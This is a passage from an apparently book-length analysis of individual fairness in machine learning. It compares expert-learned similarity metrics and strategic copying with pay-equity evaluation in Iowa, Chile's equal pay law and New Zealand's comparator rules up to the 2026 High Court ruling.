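Another way to save expert time is to predict the missing answers. *FairExpand* (Salganik, Salha-Galvan and colleagues, 2025) starts with a network, such as academic papers linked by citations, in which an expert has marked only a few pairs as similar. It first trains a model to classify the network's members, with a penalty when similar members get different outputs. A second model then predicts which other pairs are probably similar and adds them to the expert's pairs. The two steps alternate 15 times.

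On its own, the second model mostly added pairs among people the expert had already mentioned, so Salganik and colleagues also add some pairs at random. By the end, 40% to 60% of the people on the list had not been on it at the start.

FairExpand had the best score on five of the six networks tested. The score gives 70% of its weight to keeping the model accurate and 30% to reducing the differences between similar pairs. The largest reductions in unfair differences came with a noticeable loss of classification quality. In the Coauthor network, the measure of unfair differences fell from about 32,600 to 2,800, while classification quality fell from 0.92 to 0.78. Enforcing only the known pairs cut that measure to 8,000 and kept quality at 0.88.

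A model can easily reach a low total of differences by giving everybody nearly the same output, just as Shah removed every violation by moving all the scores towards the middle. One rival method in these tests cut the differences on the Citeseer network to zero, but its classification score was only 24% of a perfect model's. Adding random pairs also pushes outputs together, so some of FairExpand's gain may come from treating people alike even though no expert would call them similar.

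Salganik and colleagues simulated the expert too, by calculating similarity from each member's recorded features, so the missing judgements were always predictable from the data. A real expert's judgements might not be. If that expert had wrongly judged members of two groups to be dissimilar, the second model would learn to do the same for pairs the expert never saw.

### What the guarantees assume

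These methods ask for different things and tolerate different mistakes:

| Method | What the expert supplies | Form of the metric | Mistakes it allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilvento | Triplet answers and a few distances | Any, if the cutoffs can be learned | Small ones, or "too close to call" |
| Mukherjee and colleagues | Comparable groups or pairs | Mahalanobis | Random answers, or small differences within groups |
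| Gillen and colleagues | Objections to unfair pairs | Mahalanobis | None |
| Kim and colleagues | Distances for random pairs | Any | Noise that averages out |
| Olson and colleagues | Triplet answers | Low-rank Mahalanobis | Random ones that follow the model |

Every method in the table assumes that there is one true metric, which stays the same throughout the questioning even if the expert describes it badly.

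Three of the methods also assume that the metric is a Mahalanobis distance, which counts a given difference equally wherever it occurs. The gap between no experience and one year is therefore as wide as the gap between 20 years and 21. Mukherjee and colleagues partly avoid this by measuring distance between features that another model has already transformed, but then the form of the metric depends on that model.

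Most of these algorithms work only if the recorded features capture what the expert cares about. Ilvento gives the example of a student who took a year away from school. A year of illness is very different from a year's suspension, but if the file records only the gap, two otherwise identical students will have the same data, and any metric calculated from it will put them at distance zero. Kim and colleagues avoid this requirement by using the experts' distances directly instead of calculating their own.

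Finally, the experts' errors must be random, or at least small, and the experts must not share them. The same conditions apply to the jurors' ratings that Wang and colleagues used.

### Several experts who disagree

If evaluators disagree systematically, as the three consulting firms did over the same 27 jobs, the assumption of one true metric fails. An algorithm that pools their answers will still return a metric, usually without warning that the evaluators disagreed.

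Suppose 70% of arbiters see squared distances from i of 1 to j and 3 to k, and the other 30% see the reverse. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the first group names j as closer 88% of the time and the second 12%, so the pooled share is 65%. That share implies a gap of 0.63 between the squared distances, which no arbiter sees. If the two groups were equal in size, the model would place j and k equally far from i, although every arbiter thinks one of them is clearly closer.

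Ilvento suggests learning a separate submetric for each arbiter and then combining them. This keeps the disagreement visible and lets the system's operator add or drop an arbiter later without starting again. The operator must still choose how to combine the submetrics. Suppose one arbiter puts the applicants Bridget and Claire 0.05 apart and another puts them 0.5 apart. Using the smaller number respects both arbiters' limits, but it lets whoever sees the least difference set the limit for each pair, and with many arbiters it can force nearly equal treatment for everybody. Using the larger number allows a difference in treatment that the first arbiter considers unfair.

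Ilvento would take the smaller number when arbiters disagree slightly and have them discuss major disagreements. Discussion can help when one arbiter knows something the others do not, such as how a particular school grades. But the arbiters may also reach consensus the way Madigan suspected his raters did, by adjusting their scores until the result looked right to all of them.

### Several experts who share a bias

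Pooling corrects random mistakes but not shared ones, as with the raters who all marked down a women's job. If three arbiters each have an independent 88% chance of naming j, a majority will name j 96% of the time. (Olson and colleagues' algorithm should still receive the three separate answers, since a 96% success rate would make it overestimate the gap.)

Now suppose j comes from a poor neighbourhood, and every arbiter unconsciously adds 2.5 to the squared distance from i to j. That distance becomes 3.5, compared with 3 for k, so each arbiter names j only 38% of the time. A majority of 101 arbiters would then name k more than 99% of the time. With more questions, the error bound would keep shrinking, but the estimate would approach the wrong K because it would include the shared bias. The assumption that the arbiters do not share their errors has failed.

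Ilvento rules out explicit bias by definition and treats implicit bias as an open problem. One proposal is to ask arbiters whether a sensitive feature, such as race, should affect a given comparison. If they say no, the system shows the same case to other arbiters with that feature hidden or changed and checks whether the answers differ. Ilvento admits that this would not detect every bias. It would detect an arbiter who marks down a job after learning that women do it, but not one who thinks that data entry or caring for difficult patients deserves little credit, because that arbiter would give the same answer with the workers' sex hidden.

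Arbiters with different backgrounds might expose such a bias, since their answers would differ. Ilvento asks whether historically disadvantaged groups should choose some of the arbiters and whether arbiters should have to pass a test for bias, but leaves both questions to philosophers and policymakers.

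## Iowa: evaluators who knew the pay, and points revised after the study

Ilvento proposed showing arbiters the same case with a sensitive feature hidden or changed, to see whether their answers differ. Personnel researchers had already run such experiments on job evaluators in the 1970s and 1980s. They gave raters the same job under a man's title or a woman's, and sometimes varied what they told the raters about its pay. One experiment took place in Iowa, where the state government was also rating its own jobs and bargaining over the results.

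### Raters who see a job's pay

Mount and Ellis (1987), in *Investigation of Bias in Job Evaluation Ratings of Comparable Worth Study Participants*, tested 53 evaluators at the University of Iowa. Each had 20 hours of training and had spent more than 100 hours rating jobs while the university introduced a comparable worth pay system. The researchers made up the pay stated for each job. The evaluators gave higher ratings to jobs with high stated pay than to jobs with low stated pay, although the effect was smaller than in other experiments.

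Mount and Ellis also found weak evidence that the evaluators favoured women's jobs. According to Rynes, Weber and Milkovich (1988), in *The Effects of Market Survey Rates, Job Evaluation and Job Gender*, the test used two jobs, each with one description and two titles: orderly or nurse's aide, and YMCA or YWCA recreation director. The women's titles scored higher, with p < 0.08. This means that if titles had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least that large in fewer than 8% of such experiments. Researchers usually want fewer than 5%. Rynes and colleagues suspected that people trained to look for pay discrimination had tried especially hard to avoid it.

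Other experiments mostly found that a job's sex label had little effect on its ratings and that its pay had more. Schwab and Grams, whose work Rynes and colleagues review, told 103 pay professionals that a job was held mostly by men or mostly by women. This did not change their ratings, but information about current market wages changed them substantially. College students responded in much the same way, except that the sex label affected their ratings of a job's complexity.

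Hornsby, Benson and Smith, in *An investigation of gender bias in the job evaluation process*, found a reason to distrust the negative results. They attached labels to four job descriptions that could fit either sex, and the labels made no difference. But ratings were biased when they used two descriptions of a jail guard that differed only in the pronouns and in whether the guard was called a "matron" or a "jailer". Raters may ignore a researcher's label and still react to a job they already think of as a woman's.

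Rynes and colleagues asked 406 pay administrators to set new pay for nine jobs from Washington State's study. One group saw only women's jobs and the other only men's, with identical figures for current pay, market pay and job points. The two groups set similar pay, which is good evidence that the administrators did not mark down women's jobs directly. But in Washington, women's jobs paid about 20% less than men's jobs with the same points. Giving both sets the same current pay removed that difference, which was the cue most likely to lower the ratings of women's jobs.

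Pay cues matter because a point plan is supposed to provide a check on pay. Suppose a men's job and a women's job both deserve 300 points. The employer pays the men's job what 300 points are worth and the women's job what 240 are worth. If raters let pay determine a quarter of each score, the men's job still gets 300 points, and the women's job gets

0.75 × 300 + 0.25 × 240 = 285

The women's job now appears to be underpaid by 45 points instead of 60. In general, if raters give pay a weight of w, the measured gap is only 1 − w times the true gap. Adding raters does not help, because they all see the same pay. Hiding the workers' sex does not help either, because the discount is already in the pay.

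An arbiter who can see a model's earlier decisions is in a similar position to the Iowa evaluators who knew the pay. Nguyen and colleagues showed participants a model's risk labels along with each pair of defendants, which may be one reason participants judged the labels fair in most votes.

### Iowa rates 800 jobs

In 1983 Iowa's legislature forbade state agencies to discriminate in pay between men's and women's jobs of comparable worth. A steering committee of legislators and the governor's staff hired the consulting firm Arthur Young to rate about 800 kinds of job, held by some 18,000 people. The economists Orazem and Mattila report in *Comparable Worth and the Structure of Earnings* that the state presumed market wages were discriminatory and told the firm to ignore them.

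Arthur Young's *Study to Establish an Evaluation System* (1984) describes how the jobs were rated. The consultants sent 4,572 employees a questionnaire about their jobs, and supervisors commented on the answers. For each job with more than five replies, the consultants picked about five that described it best. Nine teams of state employees, each with two men and two women, then rated the jobs on 13 factors. These 36 people were not the university evaluators whom Mount and Ellis tested, but they too could easily have known what the jobs paid. Every team included a personnel specialist, and the list of results in the consultants' report shows each job's pay grade beside its ratings.

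More than one team rated 90 of the jobs. Their total points agreed well (reliability 0.89), but agreement on single factors ranged from 0.94 for the number of people supervised down to 0.48 for interruptions. The consultants responded by merging levels on the scales for interruptions, work pace, and mental and visual demands. Having fewer levels reduces disagreement but also makes it harder to distinguish one job from another. If clerical workers faced more interruptions and eye strain than most employees, as seems likely, the change may have lowered the point totals for their jobs.

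The steering committee chose the weights. Education counted for 15%, complexity for 12%, and most of the other factors for 5% or 10%. According to Orazem and Mattila, the committee changed the weights twice after it saw how they affected the results. Arthur Young's stated reasons included "the different impacts on male and female jobs" and how the factors had worked in practice. Orazem and Mattila thought such changes might raise doubts about the study's objectivity.

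### What bargaining did to the proposal

In April 1984 the consultants proposed raising pay for 10,751 employees and lowering it for 7,300. Their plan would have raised pay in 79% of the jobs held mostly by women and 53% of those held mostly by men. The committee recommended freezing the pay of the 7,300, instead of cutting it, until the new scale caught up.

Contract talks with AFSCME, the union that had sued Washington State, began in July. AFSCME was a leading supporter of comparable worth, but the plan divided the workers it bargained for. Of those under union contracts, 8,800 were due raises and 5,000 were due cuts. The governor's office worried about the cost. In September the two sides agreed that nobody would drop a pay grade and that every raise would shrink by one grade and one step (a smaller increment within a grade).

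Orazem and Mattila measured the effect on 3,734 employees, about a fifth of the workforce in the plan. They applied each version's grades to the pay schedule of December 1983, so inflation and staff turnover do not affect the comparison.

| | Before | As proposed | As carried out in 1985 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women's average pay as a share of men's | 78.1% | 86.2% | 81.8% |
| Average yearly raise for women | | $1,682 | $1,360 |
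| Average yearly raise for men | | $170 | $707 |
| Estimated pay penalty for a job that only women hold | 14.6% | none | 5.8% |
| Yearly cost to the state | | $16.6 million | $18.8 million |

The penalty is the difference in pay between a job that only women hold and one that only men hold, when the jobs match on the 13 factors and the workers match on education, experience and similar characteristics. The final deal removed three-fifths of this penalty, but it raised women's relative pay by only 3.7 points, compared with the 8.1 points proposed.

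The proposal would have raised women's pay by $1,512 more than men's, but the deal raised it by $653 more. Of the $859 difference, $537 came from men getting larger raises than proposed and $322 from women getting smaller ones. The ban on cuts also had a lasting effect, because workers whose pay the committee wanted to freeze kept their old grades and so presumably kept getting raises.

Gains moved between occupations as well:

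| Group | Share who were women | Average yearly change, as proposed | Average yearly change, as carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerical workers | 97% | +$2,146 | +$1,128 |
| Social workers | 70% | +$1,966 | +$1,857 |
| Professionals | 39% | +$91 | +$1,193 |
| Computing staff | 34% | −$2,398 | +$160 |
| Supervisors | 26% | +$387 | +$1,323 |
| Transportation workers | 12% | −$1,115 | +$241 |

Clerical workers lost almost half of their proposed raise, while supervisors' average raise more than tripled. After adjusting for education, experience and market wages, Orazem and Mattila estimate that workers who had a union contract and paid dues gained up to 2.5 percentage points from the deal. In a later article, *The Implementation Process of Comparable Worth* (1990), they found that part of the gains proposed for women went to union members, supervisors and professionals.

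The reform still narrowed the gap. Zax, of the University of Colorado, compared the incomes of state and private employees in 1980 and 1990. In 1980, state employees in mostly female occupations earned substantially less, and the few men in those occupations bore most of the penalty. By 1990 the penalty had shrunk dramatically.

### Where influence can enter

Iowa's records show several stages at which someone could change a job's pay without changing the job. Each has a counterpart in a system that uses a similarity metric:

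| Stage | What happened in Iowa | Counterpart in machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Describing the job | Employees filled in questionnaires, and consultants selected some of them | Data that people can alter |
| Defining the factors | Consultants and the committee agreed on 13 | Choice of features |
| Setting the weights | The committee revised them twice | Choice of distance, such as the matrix K |
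| Rating | Teams saw one another's results, and department heads commented | The arbiters' answers |
| Setting pay | The union and the governor's office bargained | Decisions that depart from the metric |
| Appeals | Employees contested their grades, and the state changed some in 1987 | Corrections to single cases |

The definition of a factor can matter as much as its weight. Arthur Young complained that older plans gave more credit for occasionally lifting heavy objects, as men's jobs often required, than for frequently lifting lighter ones. Suppose a warehouse worker lifts one 40 kg crate a day and a laundry worker lifts 200 loads of 5 kg. A lifting factor that records the heaviest load gives them 40 and 5, while one that records the total gives them 40 and 1,000. A machine-learning engineer makes the same kind of choice when deciding whether to record a borrower's largest missed payment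 or the number of missed payments.

In the earlier example, moving ten percentage points of weight between skill and responsibility changed whether the payroll officer or the IT technician scored higher. Someone who has seen the first result can easily find a respectable argument for different weights.

Influence on the ratings is harder to see. Iowa's teams regularly received print-outs ranking every team's results by total points, and could revise their own ratings. This helped them apply the scales consistently, but also let them adjust ratings to reach a total they had in mind, as Madigan suspected his raters of doing. Department heads saw the provisional ranking of their own jobs twice. The consultants say they changed a rating only after checking a complaint against the questionnaires and other documents.

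Appeals are also biased, because few people will appeal their job's score for being too high. Appeals therefore mostly correct mistakes that lowered someone's pay, and only for people who know how to appeal.

### Copying people who succeeded

An employee who fills in a questionnaire can describe ordinary duties in the language of a better-paid job. Computer scientists study the same behaviour under the name strategic classification. In the usual model, a person with features x changes them to x′ in order to maximise

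f(x′) − λc(x, x′)

where f is 1 if the system accepts the person and 0 if it does not, c is the cost of the change, and λ sets how much the cost matters. Each person responds to the rule alone.

Lv, Mao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Independent Manipulation* that an applicant can get accepted without knowing the decision rule under a strict version of individual fairness, in which any two people within a distance δ of each other must get the same decision. She can find someone the system accepted and move to within δ of that person. In the model, each applicant sees only some accepted people, usually those nearby, and copies whichever one gives the best result after costs. An applicant who sees no accepted person changes nothing.

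Suppose an applicant is at 50 on some scale and knows that the system accepted someone at 60. To count as similar to that person, she must reach 56 if δ is 4, but only 52 if δ is 8. A rule that protects more people as "similar" therefore also makes it easier to copy an accepted applicant.

Taken literally, the strict rule means that if other applicants are at 57, 54 and 51, the system must accept all of them along with the person at 60, because each is within 4 of the next. In a large population, chains like this could connect almost everybody. Lv and colleagues avoid this by penalising unequal decisions in training instead of forbidding them.

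The Lipschitz condition of Dwork and colleagues also avoids it, because chances can fall gradually along the chain. But it still rewards copying. If the system approves someone with probability 0.9 and an imitator gets within a distance of 0.05 of that person, the imitator's chance must be at least 0.85. A lender that can no longer tell the two apart may lower both chances, which hurts the honest applicant.

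Lv and colleagues tested their model with simulated people on seven datasets, on subjects such as credit, income and spam. Applicants whom the system first rejected were accepted more often when they copied others than when they changed their features independently, and the gap grew with δ. Classifiers trained to expect independent changes typically lost 2% to 4% in accuracy when people copied one another. The researchers then trained classifiers on simulated copying, randomly replacing a fifth of the people each applicant could see so that the classifier would not depend on one pattern of who could see whom. On the artificial dataset, this raised accuracy under copying from 75.9% to 86.1% and cut the rate at which similar people got different decisions from 10.2% to 5.1%.

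Copying could improve consistency, the second measure, even without the new training, because imitators gathered around people the system already accepted. An auditor who looked only at consistency might therefore record people gaming the system as an improvement in fairness.

The simulation assumes that copying changes a person's features but not the correct decision about them. But an applicant who copies a successful borrower by paying off a debt has become a better risk, and an employee who takes on a colleague's harder duties has a harder job. Someone has to check whether the person or job has changed, or only the description. Iowa's consultants interviewed about 150 employees, partly to resolve discrepancies in the questionnaires and partly so that people who wrote poorly would not lose points. The interviews could therefore expose exaggerated descriptions or improve modest ones.

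### Changing the metric on purpose

Some changes to a measure are meant to make it fairer, and Dwork and colleagues discuss such changes in connection with affirmative action. One argument for affirmative action is that a measure may miss potential that people lacked the resources to develop. On this view, the strongest members of a disadvantaged group resemble the strongest members of the majority, even if their records look more like those of weaker majority members.

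Suppose three minority applicants score 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, three majority applicants score 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and the distance between two people is the difference in their scores. The earthmover distance between the groups is the smallest average distance that can be achieved by pairing each minority applicant with a different majority applicant. Here it is 0.2. Dwork and colleagues prove that under the Lipschitz condition the groups' average chances of approval can differ by at most this amount. They suggest looking for a new metric that stays as close as possible to the old one but makes the earthmover distance small, mainly by changing distances between people in different groups and keeping those within each group the same.

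Adding 0.2 to each minority score reduces the distance between the groups to 0, so their average chances must be equal. The old metric matched the strongest minority applicant with the weakest majority applicant, and the new one matches that applicant with the strongest. But the two applicants who both scored 0.7 are now 0.2 apart, so the system may treat them differently.

Subtracting 0.2 from the minority scores would be just as easy, and the condition would enforce the result just as strictly. The new metric is more accurate if the old scores understate what minority applicants can do with equal resources. A university could test part of this claim by following the students it admits, though their later grades may also reflect unequal treatment.

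The evaluators in Mount and Ellis's experiment may have been making a similar adjustment. By the plan's standard, an orderly and a nurse's aide with identical descriptions deserve identical points, so any difference is an error. A rater could reply that descriptions of women's jobs tend to leave out duties, as Arthur Young had found in earlier studies. If so, it is better to correct the description, as Iowa tried to do with its questionnaire, because anyone can then check the missing duties. If a rater adds points without changing the description, no one else can tell whether they make up for an omission or express a preference.

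The steering committee's revised weights are harder to classify. Changing a measure after seeing the results does not prove manipulation, since some faults, such as a factor that counts the same thing twice, may become visible only in the totals. A good reason for a revision must identify such a fault. It is not enough to say that women's jobs scored too low, because the study was supposed to find out how high they should score. But a lopsided result is a reason to look for a fault, especially when the first weights came from people used to plans that favoured men's work.

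A committee could guard against favouring particular jobs by revising its weights using a random half of the jobs, then applying them unchanged to the other half. It could still favour one sex, since both halves would include men's and women's jobs. To check for that, outsiders need the weights from before and after each revision, and the reasons for the changes.

The 1984 bargain affected pay more openly than the revision of the weights did. The union and the governor's office left the points alone and agreed to pay some jobs more than their points implied. Orazem and Mattila could therefore estimate the 5.8% penalty that remained. If the two sides had instead raised the points of the jobs they wanted to protect, pay would have matched points more closely, and the same calculation would have given a smaller penalty even if everyone were paid the same amount as before.

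## Chile and New Zealand: changing who may be compared with whom

Iowa's officials revised the points and then bargained over the pay. A government or an employer can also leave every score unchanged and change which workers count as comparable. Some Chilean firms did this by changing whom they employed, while New Zealand's Parliament rewrote the rules on comparators, the people or jobs that workers compare themselves with when they claim unequal pay.

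### Why a firm might employ only one sex

Many equal pay laws at first covered only men and women who did equal work, and employers could avoid them by giving the two sexes slightly different duties or job titles. In 1964 a manufacturer told the Washington Post that it would downgrade some women's jobs and give the better-paid duties to men. Legislators later extended many of these laws to "similar" work, which made them harder to avoid. By January 2023, state laws of this broader kind covered 45.9% of the US workforce. In *Equal Pay for Similar Work*, Gentile Passaro, Kojima and Pakzad-Hurson (2024) argue that firms can still avoid the broader rule by employing only men or only women.

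In their model, two firms compete for the same workers, say 200 men and 100 women, who all do similar work. Each worker is worth some hourly amount to either firm, which may reflect skill or the prejudices of customers or managers. Without a law, the firms outbid each other until everyone earns what the firms think they are worth. If the firms value men and women at the same average of $20, that is also what each group earns on average.

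Now suppose a law requires each firm to pay men and women the same for similar work. A firm employs a man whose work is worth $18 an hour, another whose work is worth $26 and a woman whose work is worth $20, all in similar jobs. It must pay each man what it pays her, so all three earn the same wage, even though the law doesn't require equal pay among men. If that wage is $20, the firm loses $2 an hour on the first man, and a rival that employs only men can hire away the second by offering him $21. The rival can pay the two men different wages because it employs no women.

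In the model, one firm therefore ends up with all the men and the other with all the women. Neither tries to poach the other's workers, because hiring even one person of the other sex would force it to pay all its workers the same wage. With less competition for their workers, both firms can pay them less than they are worth.

The firms must also make equal profits, since otherwise the less profitable one would do better by recruiting the other group. If each makes $400 an hour, that is $2 for each of the 200 men and $4 for each of the 100 women. Men then earn $18 on average and women $16, so the law has created a pay gap. The gap favours whichever group is larger, whatever the firms think each group is worth.

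Gentile Passaro and colleagues also built a version of their model with many firms, in which workers take time to find jobs and firms start with the staff they already have. In this version, the same separation happens more slowly. Firms that already employ nearly all men or nearly all women become single-sex first, because they need to lose only one or two people.

### What happened in Chile

Chile's first equal pay law, in 2009, forbade firms to pay a man and a woman differently for similar work, and set substantial fines. It applied only to firms above a certain size, so researchers compared firms just above the threshold with firms just below it, using records for 2005 to 2013 that link workers to their employers. In this design, called difference-in-differences, any extra change among the larger firms after 2009 is the effect of the law if the two groups would otherwise have changed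 in the same way. A public records request also confirmed that the authorities enforced the law.

| Outcome | Estimated effect of the law |
|---|---|
| Share of firms employing only one sex | Up 4.4 percentage points, from 34.3% |
| Pay gap in favour of men, where most workers were men | Up 4.3 points |
| Pay gap in favour of men, where most workers were women | Down 6.2 points |
| Pay gap in favour of men, overall | Up 2.7 points |

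To analyse the pay gap, the researchers treated each industry in each county as a separate labour market. Markets where men were the majority employed five-sixths of all workers, so the overall gap widened.

After the law, firms that employed almost only one sex became rarer by about as much as single-sex firms became more common, and women's relative pay rose where they were the majority. The model predicted both results, so they are good evidence for it. A simpler explanation, that the law made firms less willing to hire women, does not fit. Women's share of the workforce would then have fallen in many firms without reaching zero, and their relative pay would have fallen everywhere.

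The estimates describe firms close to the size threshold. A third of these firms already employed only one sex, which suggests that most were small, and a large hospital could hardly employ only men. The design also assumes the law did not affect the smaller firms. If workers who left the larger firms moved to the smaller ones, as they may have, the comparison could overstate the separation of men and women.

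In Chile, women and men were separated by firm, whereas at Westinghouse's Trenton plant they were separated by job, but the effect on a worker's rights was much the same. A woman whose firm employs no men has nobody to compare herself with under the law, no matter what men at other firms earn.

### The caregivers at Terranova

New Zealand's courts had to decide how far from her own workplace a woman may look for a comparator. Kristine Bartlett cared for elderly people at a rest home run by Terranova. The Employment Court, in *Service and Food Workers Union Nga Ringa Tota Inc v Terranova Homes* (2013), recorded that Terranova employed 106 women and four men as caregivers. Terranova paid them all between about NZ$13.75, the minimum wage, and NZ$15.00 an hour. Bartlett and her union accepted that the men earned the same as the women, but argued that caregivers of both sexes earned little because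 people thought of caring as women's work.

The Equal Pay Act 1972 has a separate test for work done mostly by women. Their pay must match what men with similar skills, responsibility and service would earn for doing that work under similar conditions and with similar effort. Terranova wanted the judges to compare the women with men in the same workplace, either the four male caregivers or perhaps a male gardener. The judges doubted that a gardener's skills and responsibilities resembled a caregiver's. They also noted that gardeners tended to earn more than caregivers, about NZ$16.56 an hour.

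They ruled that the Act compares women with a hypothetical man. If a court could look only inside the workplace, the test would be useless where every employee was a woman. They also agreed with the Human Rights Commission that comparators are only "a means to an end", and that the end is to remove sex discrimination from pay.

In *Terranova Homes & Care v SFWU* (2014), the Court of Appeal upheld the result. It held that a court estimating what the hypothetical man would earn may consider wages paid by other employers and in other sectors, and must consider any evidence that sex discrimination has held down pay for the work. The Supreme Court refused to hear a further appeal. These rulings settled what evidence counted but did not decide whether Terranova had underpaid anyone.

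The employers' group BusinessNZ made a fair complaint in *Court of Appeal* that there was no accepted method for comparing pay between female-dominated and male-dominated industries. It suggested that the government might legislate.

### From the 2020 rules to the 2025 law

Parliament did so in 2020, with the support of every party. According to *Pay equity's back in the spotlight for the election* (Gleason, 2026), the new framework let workers in mostly female occupations raise claims with their employers instead of going through the courts. Five years later, a coalition of the National Party, ACT and New Zealand First replaced much of it with the *Equal Pay Amendment Act 2025* (New Zealand Parliament, 2025), which went through all its stages in a single day, 6 May, and took effect on 14 May.

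| | 2020 rules | 2025 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Test for starting a claim | The claim is arguable | Evidence shows that it has merit |
| Share of women doing the work | About 60% | At least 70%, for the past ten years |
| When the work was undervalued | In the past or now | In the past and now |
| Where comparators may come from | Other sectors allowed | The same industry or sector, starting with the closest employer |
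| After a settlement | Reviews to keep pay fair | No reviews, and normally no new claim for ten years |

The Act also ended every unsettled claim. Oliver (2026), in *Surprise! The High Court finds pay equity amendment discriminated against women*, counts 33 of them, covering about 180,000 workers.

For a claim against a single employer, the two sides must now look for male comparators in that employer's workforce first. If there are none, they try similar employers, and then other employers in the same industry or sector, but they can go no further. An employer who decides that no suitable comparator exists can end the claim by giving notice. The worker can then challenge this before the Employment Relations Authority, a tribunal that can revive the claim.

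The male comparators' work need only resemble the women's in one respect, such as skills, responsibilities, working conditions or effort. The Employment Court had doubted that a gardener was a proper comparator for a caregiver. Under the 2025 rules, a care home with enough gardeners whose work takes similar effort would apparently have to use them as comparators.

Suppose a job evaluation gives four jobs equal points, but a caregiver earns $25 an hour, a gardener at the same home $26, a hospital orderly $27 and a prison officer $34. The caregiver is underpaid by $9 an hour compared with the prison officer, but by only $1 compared with the gardener. A rule requiring comparison with the gardener would therefore remove most of the apparent underpayment without changing any job's points or pay.

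Another provision bars comparators whose own work is undervalued because of sex, which protects caregivers from being compared with badly paid male caregivers. But in 2009 women made up 92% of residential aged care workers. If sex discrimination has lowered pay for nearly every job in a sector, the provision could exclude every comparator the Act would otherwise allow, and the employer could then end the claim.

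### Nearer or more distant comparators

In the note introducing its *Equal Pay Amendment Bill*, the New Zealand government argued that the 2020 rules let claims proceed without strong evidence of undervaluation, gave employers few ways to contest claims that covered too many kinds of work, and gave too little guidance on how to choose comparators. It said this made it hard to tell whether sex had caused a difference in pay. The government also wanted employers to be able to afford their obligations.

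The point about causes is serious. A caregiver and a prison officer may earn different wages because prison officers have a strong union, are hard to recruit or do dangerous work. Comparing two jobs at the same employer rules out some of these explanations, though a shortage of recruits can remain a possible one, as it did for Washington State's truck drivers. An employer may also reasonably object to being held responsible for wages that another employer pays.

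But close comparators can hide discrimination, as Bartlett complained. If discrimination has lowered pay throughout a sector, the men there are underpaid too, and comparing women with them will show little or no gap. A rule that always prefers the nearest comparator is therefore best at detecting bias within a single employer and worst at detecting bias against a whole occupation, which these claims alleged. A better rule might let both sides use distant comparators but require them to account for differences in unionization, labour shortages and danger.

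The government also had a financial stake. Public health boards bought care services from companies like Terranova, so the state paid much of the cost of any raise. Finance Minister Nicola Willis expected the 2025 changes to save $12.8 billion over four years. That figure cannot show who was right, because the savings would be large whether the old rules were too generous or were about to correct serious underpayment of women's work.

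Five unions, including the Public Service Association, challenged the reform in court. The government's lawyers said it would make the system "more robust, workable and sustainable". The unions replied that a government with good reasons would not have needed to pass the law without warning, a select committee hearing or an official analysis of its effects, according to the Association's *Govt’s pay equity defence ‘cynical and opportunistic’, unions tell High Court* (2026).

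Critics also objected to the employers' new powers, which Kaitiaki's *Pay equity changes ‘a major regression in women’s rights’* compared to a veto. The comparison better fits the new right to leave a claim against several employers without giving a reason, because nobody can challenge that choice before the Authority. It is too strong for an employer's decision that no comparator exists, which the Authority can reverse. The nurses' union tested the law with new claims for nurses at Hospice, Plunket (a child health service) and Bupa, and a Plunket nurse told reporters that Health New Zealand, the public health agency, had blocked the claims.

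### The law after the 2026 election

On 19 November 2026, Justice Paul Radich of the High Court ruled for the unions on most points. He declared the amended Act inconsistent with the Bill of Rights because it discriminates against women in mostly female occupations, who now face obstacles that other workers do not. 1News reported in *High Court rules Govt's pay equity scrapping breached women's rights* (2026) that the government had produced "nothing tangible" to show that the old system was failing. Radich found that the government's main motive was to save money, and that it could have done so with less harm to women, for instance by letting existing claims continue. He rejected the unions' argument that passing the Act without consultation breached their right to natural justice.

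A rule adopted to save money can still measure underpayment sensibly, so the finding about motive does not by itself show that nearer comparators are worse. The finding that the old system had no demonstrated fault is more damaging, because the government had justified the change as fixing that system.

The ruling did not change the law. New Zealand's courts cannot strike down an Act of Parliament for breaching the Bill of Rights, so the 33 claims remain cancelled and employers must keep applying the 2025 rules, as Strydom (2026) explains in *A Paper Hat in the Rain*. If nobody appeals, or every appeal fails, the attorney-general must notify Parliament within six sitting days, and the responsible minister must report the government's response within six months, but Parliament does not have to amend the Act.

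Whether it does so depends on who governs. In the final count, the ruling coalition won 65 of the 130 seats, one short of a majority, and the opposition parties had no majority either. The centrist Opportunity Party, which campaigned on restoring the 2020 scheme, could give the coalition its majority. Labour, the main opposition party, has promised new pay equity legislation within 100 days of taking office and says it would not agree to an appeal.

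Prime Minister Christopher Luxon was still negotiating with Opportunity on 29 November, according to The Straits Times' *New Zealand PM Luxon holds 'constructive' coalition talks with Opportunity's Wong* (2026). His coalition includes ACT, whose minister Brooke van Velden led the 2025 changes that narrowed the range of comparators. A deal would therefore have to satisfy both ACT and Opportunity, which promised voters it would widen that range again. Xinhua's *New Zealand PM says coalition negotiations could take time after election deadlock* (2026) reported that another election was possible.

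### Three loan applicants

In individual fairness, too, someone must decide which people and which pairs the Lipschitz condition covers. Suppose a lender gives Ana a 0.5 chance of a loan, Ben 0.8 and Cara 0.6:

| Pair | Distance | Difference in chances | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | 0.05 | 0.3 | No |
| Ana and Cara | 0.4 | 0.1 | Yes |
| Ben and Cara | 0.4 | 0.2 | Yes |

Ana has a strong complaint, because she and Ben are nearly identical as borrowers. Now the lender moves Ben to its private bank, which has its own approval system and still gives him a 0.8 chance. The only pair left in the ordinary system is Ana and Cara, who are within the limit, so an auditor who checks that system finds no violation. Ana's chance is still 0.5, and the distance formula has not changed.

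The lender could also keep all three applicants and persuade the regulator to allow comparisons only between people who apply in the same way. If Ana and Cara applied at a branch and Ben through a broker, the violation again disappears. This restriction resembles New Zealand's ban on comparators from other sectors, and moving Ben resembles what Chilean firms did.

Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants and sends half of them to a second system. If an auditor checks each system separately, 250,000 of the 499,500 pairs of applicants go unchecked. If the lender divides the applicants by sex, the unchecked pairs are exactly those that contain a man and a woman.

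Leaving out a few pairs does less harm, because the limits on other pairs form chains, as in Shah's example. If Dev is 0.03 from both Ana and Ben, and the rules allow those two comparisons but forbid comparing Ana with Ben directly, Ana's and Ben's chances can still differ by at most 0.06. The Chilean law worked the same way when it forced a firm with one woman to pay all its men alike. A rule that forbids every comparison between two sectors removes all such links between them.

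### When there is nobody to compare with

In *What's Individual about Individual Fairness?*, the computer scientist Ben-David argues with Gourdeau and other colleagues that comparison is part of what fairness means. They describe a student who is rejected by a university and later graduates with distinction elsewhere. This success suggests that the university misjudged the student, and it becomes evidence of unfairness when the student can point to a friend from the same school who got in with lower grades.

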